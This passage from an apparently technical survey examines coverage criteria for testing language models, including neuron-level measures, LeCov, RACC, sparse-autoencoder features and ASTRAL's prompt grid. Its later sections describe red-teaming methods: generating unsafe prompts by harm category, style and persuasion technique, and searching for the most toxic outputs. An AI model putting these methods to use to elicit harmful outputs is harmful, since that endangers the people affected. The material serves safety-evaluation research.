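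$$\mathrm{CC}(X)=\frac{|E\cap\hat E|}{|E|}.$$

To check a link from neuron $x$ to neuron $y$, the tester has to separate the effect of $x$ from that of the other neurons $v_1,\dots,v_k$ that feed $y$. Each $v_i$ is scaled down according to how closely it moves with $x$:

$$v_i'=(1-\alpha_i)\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{|\mathrm{cov}(v_i,x)|}{\sum_j|\mathrm{cov}(v_j,x)|}.$$

The tester recomputes $y$ from the scaled inputs and tests statistically whether $y$ still depends on $x$. If it does, the link counts as covered. A narrow test suite will probably cover few links, because the neurons don't vary enough across its inputs for the dependence to show.

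### The cost for large models

Every criterion requires the same run of the model on the whole suite, but criteria differ in how much the tester must compute and store afterwards. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, worked out these requirements for about a dozen criteria before testing some of them on transformers.

A hypothetical network of 32 layers with 10,000 neurons each, roughly the scale of a model with seven billion parameters, has 320,000 neurons.

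| Criterion | What the tester records | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Whether each neuron has passed the threshold | 320,000 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | Whether a test has reached each section | 32 million |
| NLC | A covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer | 3.2 billion |
| Combinations of three neurons | Every on/off state of every trio in a layer | 43 trillion |
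| Paths through three layers | Every on/off state of every path | 240 trillion |

At four bytes per number, NLC's covariances take up about 13 gigabytes, almost as much as the model's weights at two bytes each. Combination and path coverage are infeasible because the number of combinations or paths grows exponentially with the number of neurons in each. Ren and colleagues dropped both measures.

They also dropped sign-sign coverage, which *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced as a stricter alternative to neuron coverage. A test suite covers a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if switching between two of its inputs changes the sign of both neurons but of no other neuron in the earlier layer. The tester must compare every pair of tests, which means 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 tests, and check a huge number of neuron pairs in each comparison. Two different sentences also seem unlikely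 to differ in the sign of just one neuron among ten thousand.

Two more criteria, neuron path coverage and importance-driven coverage, trace each output back through the weights to find the neurons that contributed most to it. Ren and colleagues excluded them because the tracing method works only for classifiers, not generative models.

Ren and colleagues dropped top-k coverage and top-k patterns because the tester has to sort each layer's neurons and, for patterns, store the combinations. But a tester who records only which neurons have ever ranked in the top k of their layer needs no more storage than for plain neuron coverage, and Xie and colleagues used this kind of criterion in LeCov on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

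The size of the training data is another obstacle. Ma and colleagues could find each neuron's range by running all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits through a small network. They called the regions outside these ranges corner cases. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so a tester would have to estimate the ranges from a sample, and they would cover only the values seen in that sample. This probably explains why, in Ren and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, 5,000 ordinary inputs that the model classified correctly reached 45% of the corner-case regions.

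Surprise coverage, which measures how far the activations on a test are from those on the training data, has a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues found that one version took more than 12 hours to assess one suite of photographs because it compared every test with a million training examples, while criteria that need less computation took minutes.

Yuan and colleagues found that tests guided by the published implementations spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. They made the calculation more than 100 times faster by rewriting it as matrix operations. Ren and colleagues report manageable times for the three criteria that need the least computation. When they generated 10,000 inputs, tracking plain neuron coverage took about 97 seconds on classification tasks and 36 minutes on text-generation tasks. Tracking neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage together took about 4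 minutes on classification and a little over 2 hours on text generation.

### Counting over tokens

Because a language model gives each neuron a new activation at every token, the tester needs a rule for combining them.

Suppose a model with four neurons writes a three-token answer, and the threshold is 0.5. Neurons 3 and 4 stay below 0.5 throughout. The other two behave as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average |
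|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.47 |

If a neuron counts as covered when it exceeds the threshold on one token, neurons 1 and 2 both count and coverage is 2 of 4. If the tester requires more than one token, only neuron 2 counts and coverage is 1 of 4. If the tester first averages each neuron's activation over the tokens, neither neuron reaches 0.5 and coverage is zero. The model and its answer are the same in all three cases, and the idea of coverage doesn't determine which number is right.

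If a neuron counts as covered when any token pushes it past the threshold, coverage rises with the length of the answers. For example, if each token independently has a 1% chance of pushing a particular neuron past the threshold, a one-token answer covers that neuron 1% of the time and a 200-token answer about 87% of the time. A test suite made up of prompts for essays could therefore score far higher than one made up of prompts for dates, even if the essays are all on one subject.

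Averaging largely removes this effect, but it also hides brief activity. A false name may be only two tokens of a 200-token answer, and a neuron active only on those two will barely change the average. Ren and colleagues still average over all input tokens because this gives a stable value for each text and works for every type of transformer.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a neuron. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention heads and of the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, but not the intermediate values used to compute attention. Xie and colleagues treat attention heads as a separate kind of unit. Two papers can therefore report "neuron coverage" of the same model using different lists of neurons and different rules for counting tokens, so their percentages aren't comparable.

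### The nine criteria of LeCov

LeCov, which Xie and colleagues published in August 2024, is a set of nine coverage criteria designed for models that generate text token by token. Four of the criteria concern attention, three concern neurons and two concern the model's uncertainty.

An attention head outputs a long vector at each token, so a tester can't compare its output with a threshold directly. Xie and colleagues reduce the vector to one number with a statistic $\kappa$, divide the range of that number into $k$ sections, and count the sections reached. For a set $A$ of heads, with $\phi_a^t(x)$ as the output of head $a$ at token $t$,

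$$\mathrm{Cov}_\kappa(X)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}|\{i:\kappa(\phi_a^t(x))\in S_i^a \text{ for some } x\in X \text{ and some } t\}|}{k\,|A|}.$$

Each of the four attention criteria uses a different statistic. The mean gives the average value in the vector, the variance measures the spread, skewness measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis measures how much extreme values contribute. These statistics discard much of the information in the vector, including the order of its values. Two vectors with the same numbers in a different order therefore have identical statistics, even though the rest of the network may process them quite differently.

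The neuron criteria are closer to the older ones:

- Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds $h$ at any token:

$$\mathrm{IHNC}(X)=\frac{|\{n: a_n^t(x)>h \text{ for some } x\in X \text{ and some } t\}|}{|N|}.$$

- Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer at any token:

$$\mathrm{ITNC}(X)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in X}\bigcup_l\bigcup_t \mathrm{top}_k(x,l,t)\right|}{|N|}.$$

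- Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds $h$ at more than $r$ tokens of the same answer:

$$\mathrm{FHNC}(X)=\frac{|\{n:|\{t:a_n^t(x)>h\}|>r \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{|N|}.$$

In the four-neuron example, IHNC is 2/4 and FHNC with $r=1$ is 1/4. If all four neurons belong to one layer, ITNC with $k=1$ is 2/4, because neuron 1 is the most active at the first token and neuron 2 is the most active at every other token.

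The uncertainty criteria don't use activations. For entropy coverage (KMEC), the tester divides the range of possible entropies into $k$ sections and counts those that the next-token distribution reaches:

$$\mathrm{KMEC}(X)=\frac{|\{i:H(x,t)\in S_i^H \text{ for some } x\in X \text{ and some } t\}|}{k}.$$

If each section is one bit wide, the Canberra example, at 0.72 bits, falls in the first section. Likelihood coverage (KMLC) has the same form but uses the average likelihood of the output at each token instead of the entropy. Both criteria have only $k$ units for the entire model, so a few long answers could cover many of them.

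### What the LeCov experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested three open models, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Vicuna. They used three sets of factual questions (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open) and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that a model may continue in a toxic way. A judge model labelled the factual answers, and Llama Guard labelled the continuations.

Their first experiment, which used mutated TruthfulQA questions, tested whether coverage rises as the starting questions come from one, two, three or all of the collection's categories. The results for LLaMA2-7B follow.

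| Criterion | One category | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: mean | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Attention: variance | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Attention: kurtosis | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| Attention: skewness | 9.2% | 19.1% |
| Neurons: any token (IHNC) | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Neurons: top-k (ITNC) | 18.8% | 32.1% |
| Neurons: several tokens (FHNC) | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| Uncertainty: entropy (KMEC) | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| Uncertainty: likelihood (KMLC) | 32.5% | 57.0% |

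All nine coverage measures rose, though by very different amounts. Top-k coverage had reached only 20% with two categories and 22% with three, so most of its rise came in the last and largest step. Results for the other two models were similar, with small exceptions such as a slight fall in variance coverage on LLaMA2-13B when a second category was added.

The results support the claim that the criteria respond to the variety of the questions, which is narrower than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that they reflect the model's "functional feature space". Answer length may also have affected the results, because questions from some categories may draw longer answers and every criterion counts coverage from any token. Even so, skewness, top-k and likelihood coverage look more useful than IHNC, which had little room left to rise.

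The second experiment tested whether coverage could help testers who can check only some of their prompts start with the ones most likely to fail. Xie and colleagues ranked prompts by the coverage each one achieved, selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%, and scored the selection by its mean absolute error, where lower is better. They compared the coverage criteria with random selection and three established methods based on the model's confidence.

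The results were mixed. On Vicuna, FHNC had an average error of 0.48 for NQ-Open, compared with about 0.56 for random selection, and it also did well on the other two question sets. On the toxicity prompts it was worse than random, with an error of about 0.95 against 0.84. Entropy coverage beat random selection on TriviaQA but was clearly worse on NQ-Open, with an error of about 0.67. Xie and colleagues recommend starting with the attention and neuron criteria and trying others if necessary. But the best criterion varied with the model and the type of failure, so a tester with a new model would need many labelled failures to choose one, and the ranking was meant to avoid that labelling.

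LeCov also used the criteria to guide a fuzzer. Its three models all date from 2023, and much more capable ones have long since replaced them. The most substantial follow-up, by Ren and colleagues, applied the older neuron criteria, NLC and causal coverage to transformers such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. It found that these criteria registered variety fairly well but errors poorly. It did not include LeCov's attention or uncertainty criteria, and its models are no newer. Neither study tested models larger than 13 billion parameters, so how any of these criteria behave on current models is mostly guesswork.

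### Thresholds and saturation

A neuron-level score depends on settings that have no obviously correct value. Ren and colleagues ran the same kind of suite, 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly, through Llama 2 and measured the suite's coverage in several ways.

| Criterion | Setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0.25 | 96.6% |
| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0.50 | 60.3% |
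| Neuron coverage | Threshold 0.75 | 37.1% |
| k-multisection | 10 sections | 98.9% |
| k-multisection | 100 sections | 87.5% |
| Causal coverage | Three layers | 1.7% |

Depending on the criterion, a developer could accurately describe this suite as nearly complete or barely begun. Coverage also depends on the model. At a threshold of 0.50, it was 60.3% for Llama 2 but 99.9% for BERT.

The settings can change the ranking of test suites as well as the size of their scores. Yuan and colleagues tested a small network that judged whether film reviews were positive, using real reviews and an equally large suite made by shuffling the words of just 100 texts. They measured how much k-multisection coverage each suite added to that of the training data. With 10 sections, the real reviews added 7.7 percentage points and the shuffled texts 3.7. With 100 sections, the ranking reversed, with the real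 reviews adding 1.9 points and the shuffled texts 3.0.

Low thresholds lead to saturation, where nearly every unit is covered and further tests can barely raise the score. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, 2,500 inputs from a single class activated 99.9% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25. Adding 2,500 inputs from a different class raised coverage to 100%, but so did adding 2,500 more from the same class, which means the varied and repetitive suites got the same score. Saturation is worse for a fuzzer, which gets hardly any feedback once almost everything is covered.

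Raising the threshold or adding sections delays saturation, but then a low score is hard to interpret. If a suite covers 37% of the neurons, the other 63% might be active only on topics the suite omitted, or on languages and formats the product will never handle. Some may never reach the threshold on any text. Unlike an unexecuted line of code, an uncovered neuron usually gives a tester no clue about which input would reach it.

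### Access to the model's internals

The tester also has to be able to observe the units. Yuan and colleagues distinguish criteria that need only the neurons' outputs from those that also need the weights and gradients (gradients show how the model's output would respond to small internal changes). Most criteria need only the neurons' outputs, but this is little help to testers outside the company that built the model. In practice, they can record these outputs only by running the model themselves, which requires the weights.

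Like Xie and colleagues, Ren and colleagues therefore studied only open models. When a company offers a model only through a chat window or a paid API, most outside testers see just the text and perhaps some token probabilities. Those probabilities might be enough for LeCov's two uncertainty criteria if the company supplied them for the whole vocabulary, but testers could not use the seven attention and neuron criteria.

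A test suite might be good for a closed model, but testers can't determine its coverage of that model by measuring coverage on an open model with the same prompts. The two networks may have different numbers of layers and neurons, and even where the numbers match, a neuron in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

The developer's staff can measure coverage of neurons, attention and uncertainty. If they published a coverage figure for a closed model, outsiders could rerun the prompts and check the answers, but they could not verify the figure unless the company let them inspect the activations.

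## Coverage of safety concepts inside the model

Individual neurons are awkward units for safety testing because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and many neurons may together represent a single concept, such as a threat. Researchers therefore tend to look for concepts as directions in a model's hidden states.

A hidden state typically has several thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number, and the weighted sum measures how far the point lies along it. For example, the two-number state (3, 4) has a score of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). If prompts about weapons score high on some direction and other prompts don't, that direction can represent weapons even if no single neuron does. A tester can then measure coverage over only the directions that matter for safety.

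### How RACC measures coverage

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use this idea to test whether models comply with harmful requests. RACC stands for representation-aware coverage criteria.

The tester starts with a calibration set of about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm that the test should include. The model processes each prompt, and the tester records its hidden states at four middle layers. For each layer, principal component analysis finds the direction along which the calibration prompts differ most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first along which they differ most, and continues in this way up to 64 directions. Every test prompt $x$ gets a score on each direction $v_j$:

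$$f_j(x)=v_j^{\top}\,(h(x)-\mu),$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's hidden state and $\mu$ is the average hidden state of the calibration set. The tester calculates coverage separately for each layer and averages the results. Because the scores depend on the prompt and not on the answer, they don't vary with random sampling as LeCov's do.

RACC has six criteria. For a test suite $X$ and $n$ directions, feature coverage is the share of directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold $\epsilon$:

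$$\mathrm{SFC}(X)=\frac{|\{j: f_j(x)>\epsilon \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{n}.$$

Intensity coverage is k-multisection coverage with directions in place of neurons and $K$ sections per direction:

$$\mathrm{FIC}(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{|\{b: f_j(x)\in b \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{K}.$$

For cluster coverage, the tester sorts the calibration prompts into $M$ clusters with similar scores and counts the clusters whose centre is the nearest one to some test prompt:

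$$\mathrm{SCC}(X)=\frac{|\{m: \text{centre } m \text{ is nearest to some } x\in X\}|}{M}.$$

Pair coverage counts pairs of directions on which the same prompt scores above a lower threshold $\epsilon'$:

$$\mathrm{PCC}(X)=\frac{|\{(i,j): i<j,\ f_i(x)>\epsilon' \text{ and } f_j(x)>\epsilon' \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The other two criteria are variations on these. Top-k feature coverage counts the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and boundary coverage counts the clusters with at least one test prompt unusually far from their centre.

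Suppose there are three directions and two test prompts with these scores:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 7 | 2 |

With RACC's default thresholds, $\epsilon=5$ and $\epsilon'=2.5$, the suite covers directions 1 and 2, so feature coverage is 2/3. Only prompt A exceeds 2.5 on two directions, so pair coverage is 1/3. If each direction runs from 0 to 10 in four equal sections, the prompts reach two sections on each of the first two directions and one on the third, so intensity coverage is 5/12. With four clusters centred at (5, 2, 0), (0, 6, 2), (0, 0, 6) and (5, 5, 5), prompt A belongs to the first and prompt B to the second, so cluster coverage is 2/4.

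A paraphrase of prompt A with scores of 6.2, 2.8 and 1.1 would change none of these figures. A harmless prompt with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would raise intensity coverage to 6/12, because no earlier prompt scored below 2.5 on direction 2. Intensity coverage can therefore rise because a prompt has little to do with a concept. In one of Wei and colleagues' case studies, the prompt that added most to intensity coverage scored in the lowest section on all 64 directions.

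Principal component analysis also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. Reversing direction 1 would turn prompt A's score into −6, and the direction would no longer count as covered. A tester who applies the formulas literally could therefore get different coverage from the same prompts.

### Padding the test suite

Wei and colleagues tested RACC by adding prompts to test suites and checking which additions raised coverage. They used three open models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands of prompts in 10 categories.

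They added an equal number of one of four kinds of prompt to each original suite: more harmful prompts from the same collection, paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, harmless instructions from an unrelated collection, or successful attacks (prompts that had got the model to comply with a harmful request). In a second version, they replaced some of the original prompts instead, which kept the suite the same size. They predicted that successful attacks would raise coverage most, ordinary harmful prompts somewhat less, and paraphrases and harmless prompts hardly at all.

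The table gives the average change over the three models, for RACC's six criteria and for five neuron-level criteria.

| Change to the suite | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Add paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
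| Add successful attacks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Substitute paraphrases | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
| Substitute harmless prompts | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Substitute successful attacks | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

Harmless prompts produce very different results under RACC and the neuron-level criteria. A tester who used the neuron-level average to choose prompts for a safety test would fill the suite with unrelated instructions. But that average combines very different criteria. On SorryBench, harmless prompts raised plain neuron coverage by only 0.56%, because it was already near 100%, but raised the number of distinct top-neuron patterns by 40.88%. Almost any new text produces a new pattern, so RACC could easily outperform that criterion. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026)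 reports that adversarial samples added more neuron-level coverage than benign ones, so the neuron-level result may also depend on the choice of harmless prompts.

RACC's averages follow the predicted order, but several individual criteria don't. On SorryBench, successful attacks raised feature coverage by 5.01%, slightly less than the 5.18% from ordinary harmful prompts, and substituting attacks lowered boundary coverage by 0.39%. On ORBench, paraphrases raised top-k feature coverage by 15.36%, slightly more than the 15.19% from new harmful prompts. On Qwen, feature coverage and pair coverage were both at or near 100% before the researchers added anything. The default thresholds are evidently too low for that model, and these two criteria saturate much as neuron coverage does.

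The difference between attacks and ordinary harmful prompts is also unstable. The paper reports results for Vicuna on SorryBench at the default settings in four experiments. Averaged over the six criteria, attacks added 0.0, 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts in three of them, and about 3 points less in the fourth, which tested different parameter settings. That fourth experiment used both collections, and attacks added less at the default settings in 10 of 12 comparisons, although the paper describes their advantage as consistent. The evidence that RACC discounts unrelated prompts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it rewards successful attacks.

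RACC also did well as a filter. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of paraphrases and harmless prompts, then selected half of the batches by how much coverage each added. On SorryBench, 70% of the selection was useful when they used all six criteria, compared with an average of 25% for the neuron-level criteria. Random selection would give about 50%, so the neuron-level criteria did worse than chance.

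### Problems with the design principles

The predicted order comes from three principles that Wei and colleagues set for any safety criterion: paraphrases should not raise coverage, harmless prompts should not raise it, and successful attacks should.

The first principle is sensible for removing duplicates, but it assumes that a model treats paraphrases alike. Cho and colleagues found many real failures with metamorphic tests, which change prompts slightly. A test suite that excludes rewordings could miss failures that depend on wording.

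Requiring coverage to rise with successful attacks makes it partly a failure detector. RACC's formulas don't use the model's answers, but the researchers judge a criterion by whether it responds to prompts that have already worked as attacks. Code coverage doesn't depend on test results, so a tester can use it even when a suite has found nothing. If a model resisted every attack available to the tester, the third principle wouldn't help compare suites, even though a developer most needs a measure other than the failure count in that situation.

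The second principle excludes most hallucinations. A question about a minor politician's birthplace is harmless under any safety policy, but a model can easily answer it falsely. A large suite of such questions might test for hallucination very well, but it should get a low coverage score from RACC calibrated on harmful prompts.

Even for harmful content, harmless prompts are harder to detect than the padding experiment suggests, because the harmless prompts in that experiment were on unrelated subjects. In another case study, the prompt that added most to pair coverage was "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It scored above the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs. The question is reasonable, but RACC may be responding to its sensitive subject.

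*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares an author with RACC, gives grounds for this suspicion. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from a model's hidden states. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the collections used in training but between 0% and 43% on two new collections of malicious prompts. When the researchers made malicious prompts harmless but kept their structure, for instance by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions, the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of them. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. These classifiers worked differently from RACC, so the results don't show that its directions have the same fault, but they do show that a classifier trained on hidden states can easily mistake phrasing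 and vocabulary for harmfulness.

### Dependence on the calibration set

The calibration set determines what RACC can measure, and its size matters somewhat. Ten calibration prompts can define at most nine directions, and with only ten, successful attacks on Vicuna added less coverage than paraphrases did. With 20, the coverage gains from added prompts mostly followed the predicted order, and with 100 the differences were clearer.

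The choice of prompts matters more. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories and then scored suites of 100 prompts. Suites from the same two categories averaged 0.44 over the six criteria, while suites from two other categories scored 25% lower, or about 0.33. The drop shows that the directions partly reflect the calibration topics. But because suites on entirely different harms still scored that high, a high score is weak evidence that a suite includes any particular harm.

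If the tester leaves self-harm out of the calibration set, the RACC score will not reveal the omission. In this respect, RACC is sometimes closer to a checklist than to code coverage, because someone has to think of each category first. When the calibration set includes all the categories, RACC scores rise with the variety of the prompts. Suites of 100 prompts from ten categories scored 52% higher on average than suites of 100 from two, while the neuron-level average rose by about 1%.

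RACC might be suitable for hallucination testing if it were calibrated on different data. Wei and colleagues mention that researchers can find directions related to truthfulness from data that induces hallucinations, but they calibrated RACC only on harmful prompts. A tester could easily collect 100 questions that a model had answered falsely and apply the same calculation to them.

Harmful prompts differ mainly in the kind of harm, so the directions of greatest difference plausibly correspond to harms. Questions that draw false answers may have little in common. They differ in subject, length and style, so principal component analysis would probably find directions for subjects such as chemistry or football. Testers could use coverage of those directions to measure the variety of the questions, which is useful, but they would learn little about truthfulness. Comparing questions the model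 answered correctly with questions it answered falsely might isolate something more relevant, but this would be a different method from RACC's, which uses only one kind of prompt.

RACC also scores the prompt before the model has written anything, so a prompt gets the same score whether the model answers correctly on one run, falsely on the next, or makes an error in the fifth paragraph of a biography. Calibrating RACC for truthfulness might help testers choose varied and difficult questions, but someone would first have to test it on real hallucinations.

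### Coverage of sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder can supply directions without a calibration set of failures. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its activation, which is zero for most features, and $b$ is a constant. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of autoencoders from the developers of the Qwen models, has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer and uses 50 or 100 of them for each hidden state. Another language model can then label a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common.

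Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage over these features. A language model first picks out the set $F$ of features relevant to a task, such as detecting toxicity. If $R$ is a large body of reference text and $X$ is the dataset under assessment, feature activation coverage is

$$\mathrm{FAC}(X)=\frac{|\{j\in F: X \text{ activates } j\}|}{|\{j\in F: R \text{ activates } j\}|}.$$

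If the reference text activates 1,000 relevant features and the dataset activates 700 of them, coverage is 70%. The other 300 features have labels, so a tester can see what examples to write next. This is rarely possible with uncovered neurons.

So far, researchers have mostly used this kind of coverage to build training data. Li and colleagues generated examples for missing features and trained models on them to detect toxicity. Coverage correlated with the resulting performance ($r=0.95$). This shows that coverage can identify useful training examples for a toxicity detector, but not that a test suite with high coverage finds more toxic outputs. The Qwen developers used a similar measure to generate safety training data that activated 99.74% of their target features. They call coverage a "first pass support estimate" because a feature counts as covered once a single example activates it,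 however weakly.

Work on benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions, is closer to release testing. *Qwen-Scope* reports that features can be used to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is without running many models on it. Its feature-based ranking of 17 benchmarks by repetitiveness had a correlation of about 0.85 with a ranking based on models' scores.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) ran ten benchmarks through Llama 3.1 8B to find what the suite leaves out. The suite effectively never activated 314 autoencoder features, about 1% of the total. Features about English football were among the most heavily covered, while one about keeping professional boundaries in roleplay was among the least, a gap that a developer preparing a safety test would want to know about. The method can find gaps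 only for concepts the autoencoder has learned to represent, and many missing features may be irrelevant to a benchmark's purpose.

### Whether features match their labels

A tester who relies on labelled features needs the list to be reasonably complete and the labels to be accurate. Research from 2026 casts doubt on both.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial hidden states built from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare. The designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, which is usually considered a good result, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If real autoencoders behave similarly, coverage will be least informative about rare concepts, while a developer may already have tested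 the common ones thoroughly.

The same researchers compared normal autoencoders on real models with versions that had important parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well (0.87 against 0.90) on a standard test of whether features have interpretable meanings. A convincing label for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses.

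Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They then used a language model to write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

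Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features selected in this way, and reasoning may be harder to capture in one feature than toxicity is. The Qwen developers identified toxic English text fairly accurately with a handful of features (an F1 score above 0.90, where 1 is perfect), although the same features worked less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. *SAE-Audit* (2026) also finds that autoencoder features are far more selective than neurons. They were strongly active 2% to 4% of the time on passages written to match a different feature's label, compared with 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions.

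Autoencoder features are thus probably better units than neurons, but a tester should check the important ones before counting them. If a feature labelled "threats" responds to the word "kill", the question about the Python process would cover it even if the suite contained no threats. Ma and colleagues' checks are a practical example to follow. They took about three hours per layer and dataset on one graphics processor, including the word-insertion tests on 100 features and the search for counterexamples on up to 20 of those that passed.

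## Coverage of prompts, requirements and kinds of failure

Testers who don't trust the labels on a model's internal features can instead make their own list of prompt types, written requirements or kinds of failure, and measure how much of it their tests cover. This usually doesn't require access to the weights. The difficulty is deciding what to put on the list.

### A grid of prompts

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, describe a tool that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Its grid has three dimensions: 14 categories of unsafe content (such as hate speech and self-harm), six writing styles (such as slang and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an authority). Each combination is a cell, so the grid has

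$$14 \times 6 \times 5 = 420$$

cells. A language model writes the same number of prompts for every cell, which avoids the imbalance of older collections, where some categories have far more prompts than others.

Each new dimension multiplies the number of cells, so adding ten languages would expand this grid from 420 cells to 4,200. ASTRAL therefore allows pairwise testing, in which every two values from different dimensions must appear together in at least one prompt. For the 420-cell grid, 84 well-chosen prompts are enough, but they leave 336 cells empty and can miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of all three values.

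ASTRAL counts a cell as filled once its generator writes a prompt for it, without checking that the prompt fits the cell. One of the paper's examples of an "unsafe" prompt is a question about how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse, which any model should answer.

Ugarte and colleagues ran 1,260 prompts, three per cell, on seven models. For comparison, they ran the same number from BeaverTails, an existing collection with the same 14 categories. On five of the models, at least two of ASTRAL's three versions produced more than twice as many flagged outputs as BeaverTails did. This doesn't show that filling the grid evenly caused the difference, because the BeaverTails sample was also balanced, with 90 prompts per category, and ASTRAL's generator could draw on 20 examples per category that had already produced unsafe answers from GPT-3.5.

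Writing style considerably affected the number of failures, while persuasion technique made little difference. A tester with the same budget might do better to drop the persuasion dimension and write 15 prompts for each of the remaining 84 cells.

### The o3-mini test

In January 2025 the same research group used ASTRAL to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model OpenAI has long since superseded. They ran 10,080 prompts, or 24 per cell (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). The judge model, GPT-3.5, flagged 122 outputs as unsafe and another 29 as unknown. The researchers read all 151 and confirmed 87 as unsafe (about 0.9% of the prompts), including 8 of the unknown ones.

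The true number is probably higher, because nobody read the 9,929 outputs counted as safe. In the earlier study, the same judge missed about 9% of unsafe outputs.

OpenAI's interface also rejected 4,491 of the prompts, almost 45%, for violating its usage policy, apparently before they reached the model. The researchers counted these as safe, which is reasonable if the released product includes the filter. They didn't know whether it would, and recommended rerunning the rejected prompts if OpenAI removed the filter. The grid was full even though much of the suite had tested the filter rather than o3-mini.

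The test also shows how much prompts in the same cell can differ. Using ASTRAL's web search for recent news, the researchers wrote one suite in November 2024 and another in January 2025. Both filled all 420 cells. In the politics category, people confirmed 2 failures from 90 prompts (2.2%) in the November suite and 29 from 450 (6.4%) in the January suite. The November rate is uncertain because it is based on only two failures. Still, Arrieta and colleagues plausibly attribute many of the January failures to prompts about Donald Trump's pardons of January 6 offenders, which nobody could have written in November.

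### Archives and filled cells

ASTRAL sets the number of prompts for each cell in advance. An archive is a grid that a search fills as it runs, keeping the strongest test found so far for each cell. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Their examples include robots, where a search might look for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight.

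Suppose a tester wants the most toxic output for each combination of topic and writing style. The search runs the model on some initial prompts, scores the outputs for toxicity, and puts each prompt in the cell for its topic and style. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and alter its prompt.
2. Run the model on the altered prompt, score the output, and work out which cell the new prompt belongs to.
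3. Store the new prompt if that cell is empty or if its output scores higher than the one already there.

For example, a slang prompt about football might produce an output with a toxicity of 0.3. An altered version of the prompt that scores 0.5 replaces the original. If a later version is about politics and scores 0.1, the search stores it in the empty politics cell, and coverage rises even though the output is harmless.

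A cell can stay empty because no prompt could have those features or because the search failed to find one, and the archive doesn't show which. A filled cell contains the worst output found so far, which may be much milder than the worst possible.

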